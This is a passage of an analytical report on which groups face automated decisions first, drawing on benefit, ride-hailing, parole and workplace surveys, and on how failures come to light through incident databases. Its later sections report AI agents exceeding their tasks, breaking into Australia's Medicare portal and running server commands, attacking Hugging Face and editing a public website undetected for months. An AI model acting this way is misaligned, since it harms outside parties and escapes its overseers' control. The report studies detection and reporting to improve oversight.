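People seem to apply the same reasoning to their own affairs. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed adults about 45 everyday and work tasks. Many were happy for AI to do much of a task but wanted to keep oversight, approval or the final decision. An agency that automates a claimant's case risks much less, since the claimant bears most of the loss. The survey measured stated preferences, however. Experienced users in Anthropic's data approved fewer actions in advance than beginners did, so the wish to approve everything may fade with practice.

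Legal barriers also distinguish the cases, but mainly where someone must approve the software before it starts. The FDA required the eye-screening company to prove its software was accurate before it could be used. Robodebt ran for four years without a legal basis, and Uber was fined years after the suspensions. Requiring a person's signature is an even weaker barrier when signing takes only 1.2 seconds.

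Volume is high in almost every row, so it does little to distinguish the cases. It probably explains why organizations build these systems at all. Once Uber had software for suspending accounts, for instance, letting it also make a small number of permanent deactivations required almost nothing extra.

Ease of checking and reversibility explain early autonomy in call routing, small refunds and coding. They don't explain it in benefit debts, driver suspensions and parole, where mistakes are hard to find and the harm is hard to undo. As in coding, though, mistakes in these settings do little harm to the deployer. This is true in coding because the developer can find and fix mistakes, and in benefits because the harm falls on the claimant.

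The power to object matters only where someone other than the deployer bears the loss. A developer who gained new legal rights against her own coding agent would have no reason to use it differently, because she already bears the losses from its mistakes. A claimant who could easily sue would shift part of her loss to the agency, and the qL term in the earlier cost model represents that part.

### Surveys of American workers

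The cases come from a few dozen companies and governments, whereas surveys can cover whole workforces. Three large surveys covered algorithmic management, the use of software to do all or part of a manager's work of assigning, monitoring, evaluating or disciplining workers. They measure how many people or firms have such tools at one moment. None records who got the tools first, and only one includes a question close to whether a person approves the result.

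In *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work*, Hertel-Fernandez (2024) used a July 2024 YouGov survey of a nationally representative sample of 1,273 American workers. About 68% reported some electronic monitoring, and about 40% said that an automated system assigned their schedules or tasks at least some of the time. Workers with more education or higher pay gave similar answers to everyone else. If low pay is a fair proxy for having little power, this counts against the hypothesis.

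Automated systems set the schedules of 52% of Black workers and 46% of Hispanic workers at least some of the time, compared with 30% of White workers. Hertel-Fernandez attributes these gaps to the occupations and industries in which people work, which suggests that employers choose the tools for kinds of jobs rather than for particular groups of workers. Power may still play a role, because discrimination can steer people into jobs where they have less of it.

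Union members were more likely than other workers to report monitoring (85% against 64%), the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Employer size may be one reason. American unions are rare in very small firms, and only 43% of workers at organisations with fewer than ten workers reported monitoring, compared with 88% at those with at least 1,000.

Union members may also know more about what their employers do. Suppose employers monitor 90% of both union members and non-members. If 94% of the monitored members notice, and 71% of the monitored non-members do, the survey will show monitoring rates of 85% and 64%, even though the true rates are equal. Hertel-Fernandez's 2026 report for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth doesn't settle whether awareness explains the gap, but it gives some evidence that it might. Union members whose contracts covered monitoring were more likely to have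 an opinion about how it affected their jobs. The report also cites the American Job Quality Survey of 18,429 adults, in which 17% of employees weren't sure how often their employer used technology to monitor their performance.

### What managers report

The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarises a survey of over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. Managers should know better than workers which tools their firm uses. In the United States, 90% said their firm had at least one of 15 tools for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers. The average was 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and the figure for Japan was 40%. A program that only records working hours counts as one of these tools, so the figures don't measure how often software makes decisions.

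Japan's low figure may not reflect workers' bargaining power, because the OECD also describes its businesses as less digitalised. Germany is a more useful comparison because its works councils can veto monitoring. Yet 78% of German managers reported at least one algorithmic management tool, the same share as in Spain. The veto evidently doesn't keep these tools out, though it may affect which ones a firm buys and how it uses them.

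The types of tool fit the hypothesis better. Across the six countries, 14% of firms had tools that sanction poor performance and 23% had tools that reward good performance. Workers have more reason to fight a sanction than a bonus. But a firm has its own reasons to be careful with sanctions, such as the risk of losing a good employee, and regulation may discourage their use.

The survey also asked firms with none of the tools why they lacked them. High cost ranked first in every country. Staff resistance ranked second everywhere except the United States, where a lack of skills did. This is direct evidence that staff with the power to object can stop a system, at least in the managers' view. But only about a fifth of firms in the four European countries lacked the tools, so resistance kept the tools out of a minority of firms there at most.

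Nearly two-thirds of firms said they consulted workers or their representatives. TUAC, the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD, says in its response, *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, that these consultations mainly involved managers. If so, many of the people whose work the software directs had no say before their firms adopted it.

### Different patterns in manual and office work

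The European Union's AIM-WORK survey reached 70,316 people in all 27 member states by mobile phone in late 2024 and early 2025. Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025) analyse it in *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*. The survey asked whether automatic systems, with little or no human input, sometimes did things that managers usually do. This question comes much closer to measuring decision authority than the questions in the other surveys.

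Such systems allocated working time for 24% of workers and tasks for 21%. Only 7% said a system could cancel or suspend their shifts if their performance score fell too low. This is the closest equivalent to the suspensions Uber drivers faced, but the question doesn't cover how often this happens or whether a worker could appeal.

Employers in transport, logistics and mining tended to track workers' location and movements and give them automated instructions. This combination affected about 7% of workers and was associated with more stress and less autonomy. Employers in finance and insurance more often monitored computer activity and used automated scores and rankings together. That combination affected about 9% and had no significant link with worse conditions. Manual workers therefore seem to fare worse under this kind of software, although office workers are at least as exposed to it.

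Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues also estimated what predicts exposure to automated management, using data on 37,269 workers. They counted how many of eight kinds each person reported, and compared people who were alike in other respects such as industry, occupation and firm size. The survey average was just under one. Compared with workers who used no digital tools, those who used only mobile devices reported 1.07 more kinds, and those who used only computers reported 0.24 more. People in elementary occupations, such as cleaners and labourers, reported 0.57 fewer than service workers. Neither income nor being a foreigner made a detectable difference, and workers with a union in the workplace reported slightly more kinds.

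These results favour the explanation based on available data over the one based on workers' lack of power. A cleaner with a mop leaves few records for software to use and has no screen on which it could give her instructions, even if she has little power to object. But the comparison may understate the effect of power. If employers give mobile devices to workers because those workers can't refuse close management, comparing only people with the same devices removes part of that effect.

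Differences between countries were also large. Workers in Poland and Spain reported about 0.5 more systems than similar workers in Germany, while those in Greece reported 0.38 fewer. Because Poland and Spain have many temporary and insecure jobs, the researchers suspect that labour-market institutions matter. The full model explained only about 13% of the variation between workers.

A finer comparison partly supports the hypothesis. Software assigned tasks to 35% of workers in Finland and 30% in Spain, but it could cancel shifts over low scores for only 1% in Finland, against 16% in Spain. Finland's strong unions might explain why software there directs workers but rarely penalizes them. However, Belgium also has strong unions, and software could cancel shifts for 11% of workers there. Unions may also give individual workers less influence than their national strength suggests. In a Finnish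 survey described by FEPS, a European think tank, fewer than half of respondents were satisfied with their employer's communication or felt able to influence how it used algorithms.

Other European figures vary so much that small differences mean little. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, cites one survey in which algorithmic management affected 42.3% of workers and another in which only 14.5% of firms used it. The surveys worded their questions differently, and counting firms gives a five-person shop the same weight as a factory with 5,000 workers. EPRS concludes that most current tools assist managers rather than fully automate their decisions.

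### Works councils and formal appraisals

Workers with more power may accept more evaluation if they can shape it. In *Works Councils as Gatekeepers*, Grund, Sliwka and Titz (2023) studied appraisals by human supervisors, using data from 2014 to 2018 on 7,769 employees at 1,053 German firms with at least 50 employees. The works council's veto covers such appraisals too, and a conciliation committee with a neutral chair settles disputes.

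At firms that said they appraised all their employees but had no works council, only 41% of employees reported having an appraisal. Employees at otherwise similar firms with a works council were 16 percentage points more likely to be appraised. Job satisfaction rose when employees began to receive appraisals at firms with a works council, but not at firms without one.

Grund and colleagues suggest this happens because works councils filter out the practices that harm workers most, which makes supervisors more willing to apply the rest. The study can't fully rule out that firms with works councils are just better organised. It didn't examine software, but it shows why high exposure in a unionised workplace doesn't prove that workers there are weak. In call centres, by contrast, having a works council was associated with less monitoring, so the effect of a veto probably depends on what the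 employer wants to introduce.

### The three versions of the hypothesis

The claim that software comes first to people with little power does not hold as a general rule. Clinics in richer areas adopted medical AI sooner, programmers were the first to use general-purpose agents on a large scale, and the surveys show little difference by pay. Doctorow's narrower claim, that the pattern holds for technology people would refuse if they could, is harder to reject, since automated dismissal notices reached Amazon's warehouses years before Meta's staff alleged anything similar. However, Cigna's batch denials affected well-paid patients early on.

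The review version, that deployers drop human review first for people with little power, has better support, but only where mistakes mainly harm someone other than the deployer and no regulator or works council stands in the way. Amazon Flex fits well, since former managers said the company tolerated mistakes because drivers were easy to replace. Robodebt fits less well than it first appears to, because the department kept human staff for claimants it knew to be vulnerable. The evidence does not include a study of the same software used on two groups that differ in power but not in cost, data or law.

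The surveys don't cover failures, so they provide no evidence on the duration version, which holds that failures last longest among the weak. Robodebt's failure lasted longer than that of England's exam grades, which fits this version, but the difference has other likely causes. The duration version is therefore plausible but hasn't been properly tested.

### Do high-stakes uses spread slowly?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, offer a rival forecast. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argued in September 2025 that new capabilities can reach millions of users overnight while changes in how people work take much longer. A better model doesn't remove obstacles such as habits, organisations and laws. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan said that AI's transformative effects would unfold over decades.

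Medicine is one of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples. They credit malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation with stopping doctors from handing their decisions to AI. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

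All these safeguards mean that a wrong diagnosis has serious consequences for the doctor, the clinic or the software's maker. The argument therefore works well where the stakes are high for the deployer, but badly where they are high only for the affected person. Losing a home over a false fraud finding is as serious as many medical errors, and Michigan automated those findings with no comparable delay. *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*, from Narayanan and Kapoor's own newsletter, describes the problem and says that governments, banks and employers already use predictions to decide whom to investigate for child maltreatment, approve for a loan or hire.

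Critics also doubt that slow change so far implies slow change later. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the original essay, grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. The cases can't settle that dispute. Most involved crude software, so they show how deployers behave when capability is not the obstacle. If better AI makes human review look less necessary, the remaining protection will come from liability, law and the deployer's own losses, which Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on.

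### Where authority is likely to come next

The remaining predictors of early autonomy are how much the deployer itself loses per error, legal barriers that apply before a system starts and, where other people bear the losses, those people's power to object. High volume also favours early autonomy. The table applies these predictors to five settings. The confidence figures are judgements, not the output of a model.

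| Setting | Forecast for the end of 2029 | Confidence | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Most American employers with over 1,000 staff let software reject some qualified applicants whose applications nobody opens | 85% | A representative audit finds that most of these employers have a person open every qualified application |
| Tenant screening | Most of the 50 largest American landlords let software refuse some applicants before a person reads the file | 75% | Records show that at least half of them have a person read every file before a refusal |
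| Immigration | At least five of the G7 countries still require an officer to approve each refusal of a visitor visa | 80% | Three or more of them issue refusals that no officer has approved |
| Account closures | Most of the ten largest social media and payment companies permanently close some accounts without prior human review | 90% | Audits show that staff review every permanent closure first at five or more of them |
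| Benefits | A national or American state agency has, since 2026, used machine learning to cut or stop payments before an official opened the case | 70% | No court, auditor or agency has documented such a scheme by the end of 2030 |

In hiring, an employer seldom learns that it rejected the best applicant, and the second-best is usually good enough. If 500 people apply for a job and each application takes three minutes to read, reading them all takes 25 hours and, at $40 an hour, costs $1,000. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Manager in the Machine* (2026), a briefing from a forecasting firm, reports that over 90% of employers already use automation to filter applicants, and warns that employers using similar filters could all reject the same person. Some of these filters, though, may only sort applications for a person to read.

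Hiring could also help show whether cost or power matters more. If cost does, software will reject applicants for a well-paid graduate job as readily as applicants for a warehouse job, as long as both jobs attract hundreds of people. If power does, people will keep reading applications for the graduate job longer, even with the same number of applicants. The first outcome seems more likely, at perhaps 70%. Strong evidence against it would be a study finding that people read twice as many graduate applications as warehouse ones, at equal volume and cost per application. A person will probably still approve nearly all job offers, because a bad hire is expensive.

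A landlord with ten applicants for one flat loses little by refusing a reliable tenant, but may lose months of rent by accepting an unreliable one. Software that refuses too many people therefore suits the landlord, much as wrongful refusals of parole suit a politician. The forecast covers only large landlords because someone who lets a single flat makes too few decisions to need a system and often meets the applicants. Human review should increase in cities where many flats stand empty, because each wrongly refused tenant then costs the landlord rent. If automatic refusals stayed just as common there, the explanation based on the landlord's own loss would look much weaker.

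Automatic visa refusals probably won't come early, even though visa applicants have almost as little power as prisoners. Applicants usually live abroad and can't vote in the country that refuses them. But visa officers, like parole boards, can already refuse almost anyone, so they gain little from a formula. Governments save more work by letting software approve travellers they consider low-risk. The likelier danger is that officers will approve the software's refusals after a few seconds each, as Cigna's doctors did with claim denials. Louisiana's parole law makes this forecast less certain, because a single legislative session was enough to make a score binding.

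Social media and payment companies have millions of users, earn little from most of them and can restore an account after a mistake. Fraud can cost a payment company money within minutes. Ordinary users will probably have to appeal after an AI system closes their accounts, while companies keep a person in charge of closing the accounts of their largest advertisers and merchants. The second prediction is about 75% likely to be right. It would be wrong if large customers lost their accounts without prior review as often as everyone else.

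Benefit agencies meet almost all the conditions that favour early authority: they handle many cases, lose little money from a wrongful refusal, and deal with claimants who struggle to appeal. Robodebt and the Dutch childcare affair are the main reasons the forecast is no higher than 70%, because officials elsewhere know how much those scandals eventually cost. Agencies are more likely to begin with a temporary hold on payments than with a debt, since a hold looks reversible, though it may not be for a family that can't pay its rent that week.

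## Where failures happen first and where they are noticed first

The settings where software makes the most mistakes may not be the ones with the worst reputation. The number of failures that the public knows about, K, depends on three things:

K = N × w × p

N is the number of decisions, w is the share that are wrong, and p is the chance that a wrong decision becomes public. The figures in this example are invented.

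| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Share wrong | 5% | 1% |
| Wrong decisions | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of errors made public | 0.5% | 40% |
| Known failures | 250 | 400 |

An airline could look worse than a benefits agency that made 50 times as many errors, because the airline's customers post screenshots, while the agency sends unexplained letters to people who don't know each other. A regulator that relied on news coverage to decide where to inspect would choose the airline.

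Even when p is low, some errors will become public if the system makes enough of them. If the system in setting A makes its million decisions in a year, one of its errors becomes public about every day and a half. But each can look like an isolated mistake until somebody connects them.

### Who exposed the failures, and how long it took

The next table gives the detection delay for failures from the earlier cases and for a 2026 breach of an Australian government website. Where a deployer still disputes that its system failed, the table uses the date of the first public account.

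| Failure | Who exposed it | First wrongful decisions | First exposed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna's batch denials | Journalists and former staff | By 2014 | 2023 | About 9 years |
| Uber's automated suspensions | Drivers and a human rights group | 2018 | 2020 | About 2 years |
| MiDAS fraud findings | Claimants and their lawyers | October 2013 | 2015 | 1 to 2 years |
| Robodebt | Claimants and journalists | July 2015 | December 2016 | 1 year 5 months |
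| Air Canada's chatbot | A customer, through a tribunal | November 2022 | February 2024 | 1 year 3 months |
| Amazon's dismissals of workers on leave | Workers and journalists | Spring 2020 | 2021 | About 1 year |
| Louisiana's parole bar | Journalists | August 2024 | April 2025 | 8 months |
| Medicare portal breach | OpenAI's own review | 19 June 2026 | 10 September 2026 | 83 days |
| PocketOS deletion | The user | 24 April 2026 | 25 April 2026 | 1 day |
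| English exam grades | Students | 13 August 2020 | 13 August 2020 | None |

Call centres are missing because the disputes there were about monitoring in general, so there is no first wrongful decision to date.

The visibility of a failure explains these delays better than the power of the people it affects. Prisoners have the least power of anyone in the table, yet journalists exposed the parole bar within eight months, while Cigna's patients, many of them in good jobs, waited about nine years. Louisiana passed its rule in a public vote and wrote to prisoners about it, whereas a patient with a denial letter couldn't see that a doctor had spent only a second on the claim. People notice a missing database or a lower grade than expected at once.

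Power seems to matter more after a failure is public. England withdrew its exam grades in four days. Australia kept averaging incomes for almost three years after the first press stories, Uber was fined six years after the complaint, and Louisiana still has its rule.

The table also leaves out failures that nobody has noticed yet, which makes recent systems look better than they are. If a fault in a system introduced in 2025 takes nine years to surface, it can't appear in the table until 2034. Any failure from 2026 that is already known must have been noticed within a year, so the delays for AI agents are short partly because the failures are recent.

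### How incident databases collect their entries

Public databases of AI incidents collect failures from many settings but depend heavily on the news. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) compares two of the best known. Contributors send articles and other documents to the AI Incident Database (AIID), whose editors decide what to include. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor takes clusters of articles from a news service and uses language models to classify them. At the time of the comparison, the AIID had 1,460 incidents and the OECD's monitor had 9,218, plus 5,312 hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm. Part of the gap arises because the OECD's software processes articles in four-day windows, so a follow-up article weeks later can become a second incident.

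An error has to pass six filters to be counted, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, and make a record that survives. The record must then reach somebody who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition. Differences in pass rates multiply across the six filters. If each filter lets through 86% of errors, about 40% reach the database, the same share that became public in setting B. If each lets through 41%, only about 0.5% do, as in setting A.

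*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed 962 incidents from the AI Incident Database (AIID) and concluded that they are neither complete nor representative, because journalists favour surprising or controversial events and nearly all the articles are in English. According to Mengesha and colleagues, only 123 named contributors supplied 84% of the AIID's submissions. In AIAAIC, a similar database, 46.9% of incidents came from the United States, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, warns that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies.

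The bias doesn't exclude weak groups altogether. Richards and colleagues found that 34% of the incidents harmed vulnerable people, a category that includes those hit harder because they are poor or elderly. Nobody knows the figure for all AI failures, so we can't tell from the 34% whether such people are under-represented.

Incident records are more clearly biased against slow harm. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes that its two source databases define an incident as a single event, so damage that builds up over months is unlikely to appear. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) found the same problem in 1,331 incidents involving children. Every account in that collection also came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform rather than from a child. A benefits program that underpaid 100,000 families by $3 a week might never produce an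 event to report.

Incident counts can rise even while the software improves. The AIID had two incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025 involving Americans who sought support from chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues estimated from usage figures that the chatbots responded badly in 2.4 million of 4 million such conversations in 2024, and in 4 million of 12 million in 2025. By these estimates, the total harm grew but the failure rate fell from 60% to 33%. The estimates are rough because they extend OpenAI's data to other companies' chatbots.

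Familiarity can also lower the counts. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that public attention inflates the AIID's numbers while routine failures get less and less coverage, and says the second effect is probably much larger. A database can therefore show that a kind of failure happens and give a minimum for how often it happens, but a fall in its count could mean that reporters have lost interest rather than that failures have become rarer.

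The entries also seldom explain the cause. Since 2023 the AIID's editors have tagged responses from the companies or agencies responsible. Richards and colleagues checked the tagged reports and found that 97% weren't official responses. Many recorded the reactions of victims or legislators, or a quote a journalist had obtained.

### The Medicare portal breach

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from another government body, the agent turned to the Medicare site. It found a way to run commands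 on the server, and it read parts of internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records or personal information.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs. The company took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. It wrote to an address meant for security tips from the public, and agency staff didn't see the message for almost 36 hours. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard four days later. The government had told the public by 24 September (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

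Neither Services Australia nor the Australians whose health spending it records were using the agent. The people affected in the earlier cases were at least connected to the deployer, as its workers, customers, claimants or prisoners. A national government usually has far more power to object than any of them, but this one couldn't object for 83 days because it didn't know what had happened.

The government acted fast once it knew. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). By 10 November his government had finished a review, accepted its 18 recommendations and announced plans for an AI safety regulator. This fits a tentative finding by Richards and colleagues that organisations harmed by AI tend to get a more substantial response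 than individual users do.

Another breach by OpenAI's agents became known much sooner. Fortune (2026) dates the main part of the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to 8–13 July, and OpenAI reported it on 21 July, according to the law firm Sparke Helmore. Hugging Face also made its own disclosure, which Services Australia could not do because it had not noticed its breach.

The Next Web reported that manual audits and outside researchers, never automated detection, had found OpenAI's and Anthropic's escaped agents. In one case, agents spent two months editing a public website. Anthropic found its incidents by auditing 141,006 evaluation runs, but only after OpenAI's first incident became public.

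The public record also covers a small part of what the companies are examining. OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). In October it disclosed four more incidents, including two that it rated critical and had not discovered or disclosed for months (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). Parekh's newsletter article *AI* (2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes. Many may be trivial, but outsiders cannot check.

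### Do old failures predict new ones?

Robodebt and MiDAS are worth learning from, even though they were simple programs and an AI agent would probably not make their particular mistakes for the same reasons. Much of the damage came from letters that explained too little, missing human checks, and officials who gained from ignoring complaints. An agency that gave an AI agent the same authority and sent the same letters would probably take just as long to notice a fault, however good the model was.

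A fixed rule makes the same error every time, so one well-understood case exposes all the others. Once a tribunal had found that averaging income couldn't prove what one person earned, the same reasoning applied to every debt based on averaging. An agent, by contrast, might wrongly refuse two claims for unrelated reasons. If it errs at random on 2% of claims, 20 claimants who compare letters have a 67% chance of finding no mistakes.

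Agents can also do harm unrelated to the decisions their deployer assigned them. Robodebt's software could send a wrong debt notice, but it couldn't have broken into another agency's website.

Failures can be easier to trace in the newer systems because agents can leave detailed records of the tools they used and the steps they took. OpenAI found a June breach in August because it still had data from the runs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases mostly hold only high-level information, so these records help only if companies keep them and share them with investigators.

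The data needed to settle the question don't exist yet. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 public disclosures about AI agents, 92 of them failures that no attacker had triggered. It leaves out older programs that decide people's eligibility, so it can't be used to compare those programs with AI agents.

Even comparisons within the registry can mislead. Among its records of generative AI systems that took actions, 54% of those about fully autonomous systems involved real harm, compared with 8% of those about systems that needed human approval. Kumar and colleagues warn against reading this gap as an effect of autonomy, because only two of the records in the approval group were attacks or failures in actual use. The rest were mostly researchers' demonstrations and reports of weaknesses.

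The old cases are a reasonable guide to who will notice when an agent makes decisions about benefits, jobs or insurance, and to how slowly officials will respond, but a poor one to how often agents will go wrong.

### What would shorten the delay

Random audits are the most promising measure because they don't depend on anyone complaining. If 5% of decisions are wrong, a reviewer who opens 60 files at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake, whether the system has made 10,000 decisions or a million. If 1% are wrong, the reviewer needs about 300 files for the same chance. If the 93% error rate from Michigan's later review applied to MiDAS's fraud findings generally, opening three of those files at random would almost certainly have exposed the fault.

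Audits work only if the reviewer checks the decision against the facts. An auditor who rechecked only Robodebt's arithmetic would have found nothing wrong, and needed the claimants' payslips to see the errors. Audits also miss rare disasters, because a reviewer would need to open about 30,000 files to have a 95% chance of catching an error that happens once in 10,000 decisions.

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends working with deployers to get their private audit data, and logging near misses, failures that someone catches before they take effect. Both would help establish the error rate, which public incident counts can't do.

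Giving reasons with each decision should help people recognise a mistake. A claimant who read "we assumed you earned $1,000 in every fortnight" on a Robodebt notice would have known exactly what was wrong. The evidence is mostly indirect, and none of the cases compares the same system before and after a deployer began giving reasons. English students knew what grade to expect and protested at once, and drivers who obtained their Uber data helped researchers uncover changes in pay.

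Reporting duties have the best record in other industries. Richards and colleagues note that commercial aviation has become much safer over the decades, and that people in the field credit shared incident databases with much of the progress. But specialist teams investigate aviation incidents, and a plane crash is much harder to overlook than a wrongly refused benefit. A duty to report failures would therefore achieve less here than in aviation unless somebody was also looking for them.

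If the law had required OpenAI to notify Services Australia within 72 hours of recording the Medicare breach, the agency would have heard by 15 August, 26 days sooner than it did. The deadline would not have shortened the first 54 days of the delay.

Existing reporting duties are narrow. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, who don't have to publish the reports. Laws in California and, from 2027, New York cover only a handful of leading AI developers and the most serious harms. Mengesha and colleagues found no other AI-specific reporting duties anywhere as of May 2026. None of these laws requires an American landlord to report that their software wrongly refused tenants.

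Australia may go further. The review that followed the breach told the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government accepted that advice, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this created no duty and set no start date. The recommendation names misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents by agents, so a law based on it could still miss another failure like Robodebt, where the software does exactly what officials told it to do.

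Publishing appeal results is inexpensive and would have helped in Australia, where claimants kept winning at a tribunal whose decisions other claimants couldn't read. American health insurers' high rates of reversal on appeal became a political issue partly because researchers and an inspector general published them. Publishing these rates works best alongside a random audit, which also covers decisions that nobody appeals.

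### What to watch

Incident counts are hard to interpret without knowing the total number of decisions, so the most useful new information would be deployers' figures on how many decisions their software makes and how many a reviewer later reverses. When a setting with many decisions has few reported failures, most failures may simply not have become public. Suppose hiring software screens ten million applications, wrongly rejects 2% of them, and one wrong rejection in 100,000 becomes public. Outsiders would hear of two failures out of 200,000. Hiring, tenant screening and benefits, where software is likely to gain more authority, could all look safe because so few of their failures become public.

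If auditors and deployers begin to find more failures than victims and journalists do, failures are probably being noticed sooner. That shift seems unlikely soon. When the next automated benefits failure affecting at least 10,000 people comes to light, there is perhaps an 85% chance that claimants, their lawyers or journalists will have exposed it, and a 70% chance that it will have lasted more than a year.

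For AI companies, the figure to follow is the number of days between an agent's breach and the first warning to whoever it harmed. A fall well below the 83 days of the Medicare case would be encouraging if it held for incidents at least a year old, because more recent records may omit breaches that haven't been discovered yet. Australia's planned legislation could speed up these warnings. There is about a 60% chance that Australia will have a binding deadline for reporting AI incidents by the end of 2027, and about a 15% chance that it will have one that also covers wrongful decisions about benefits or jobs.
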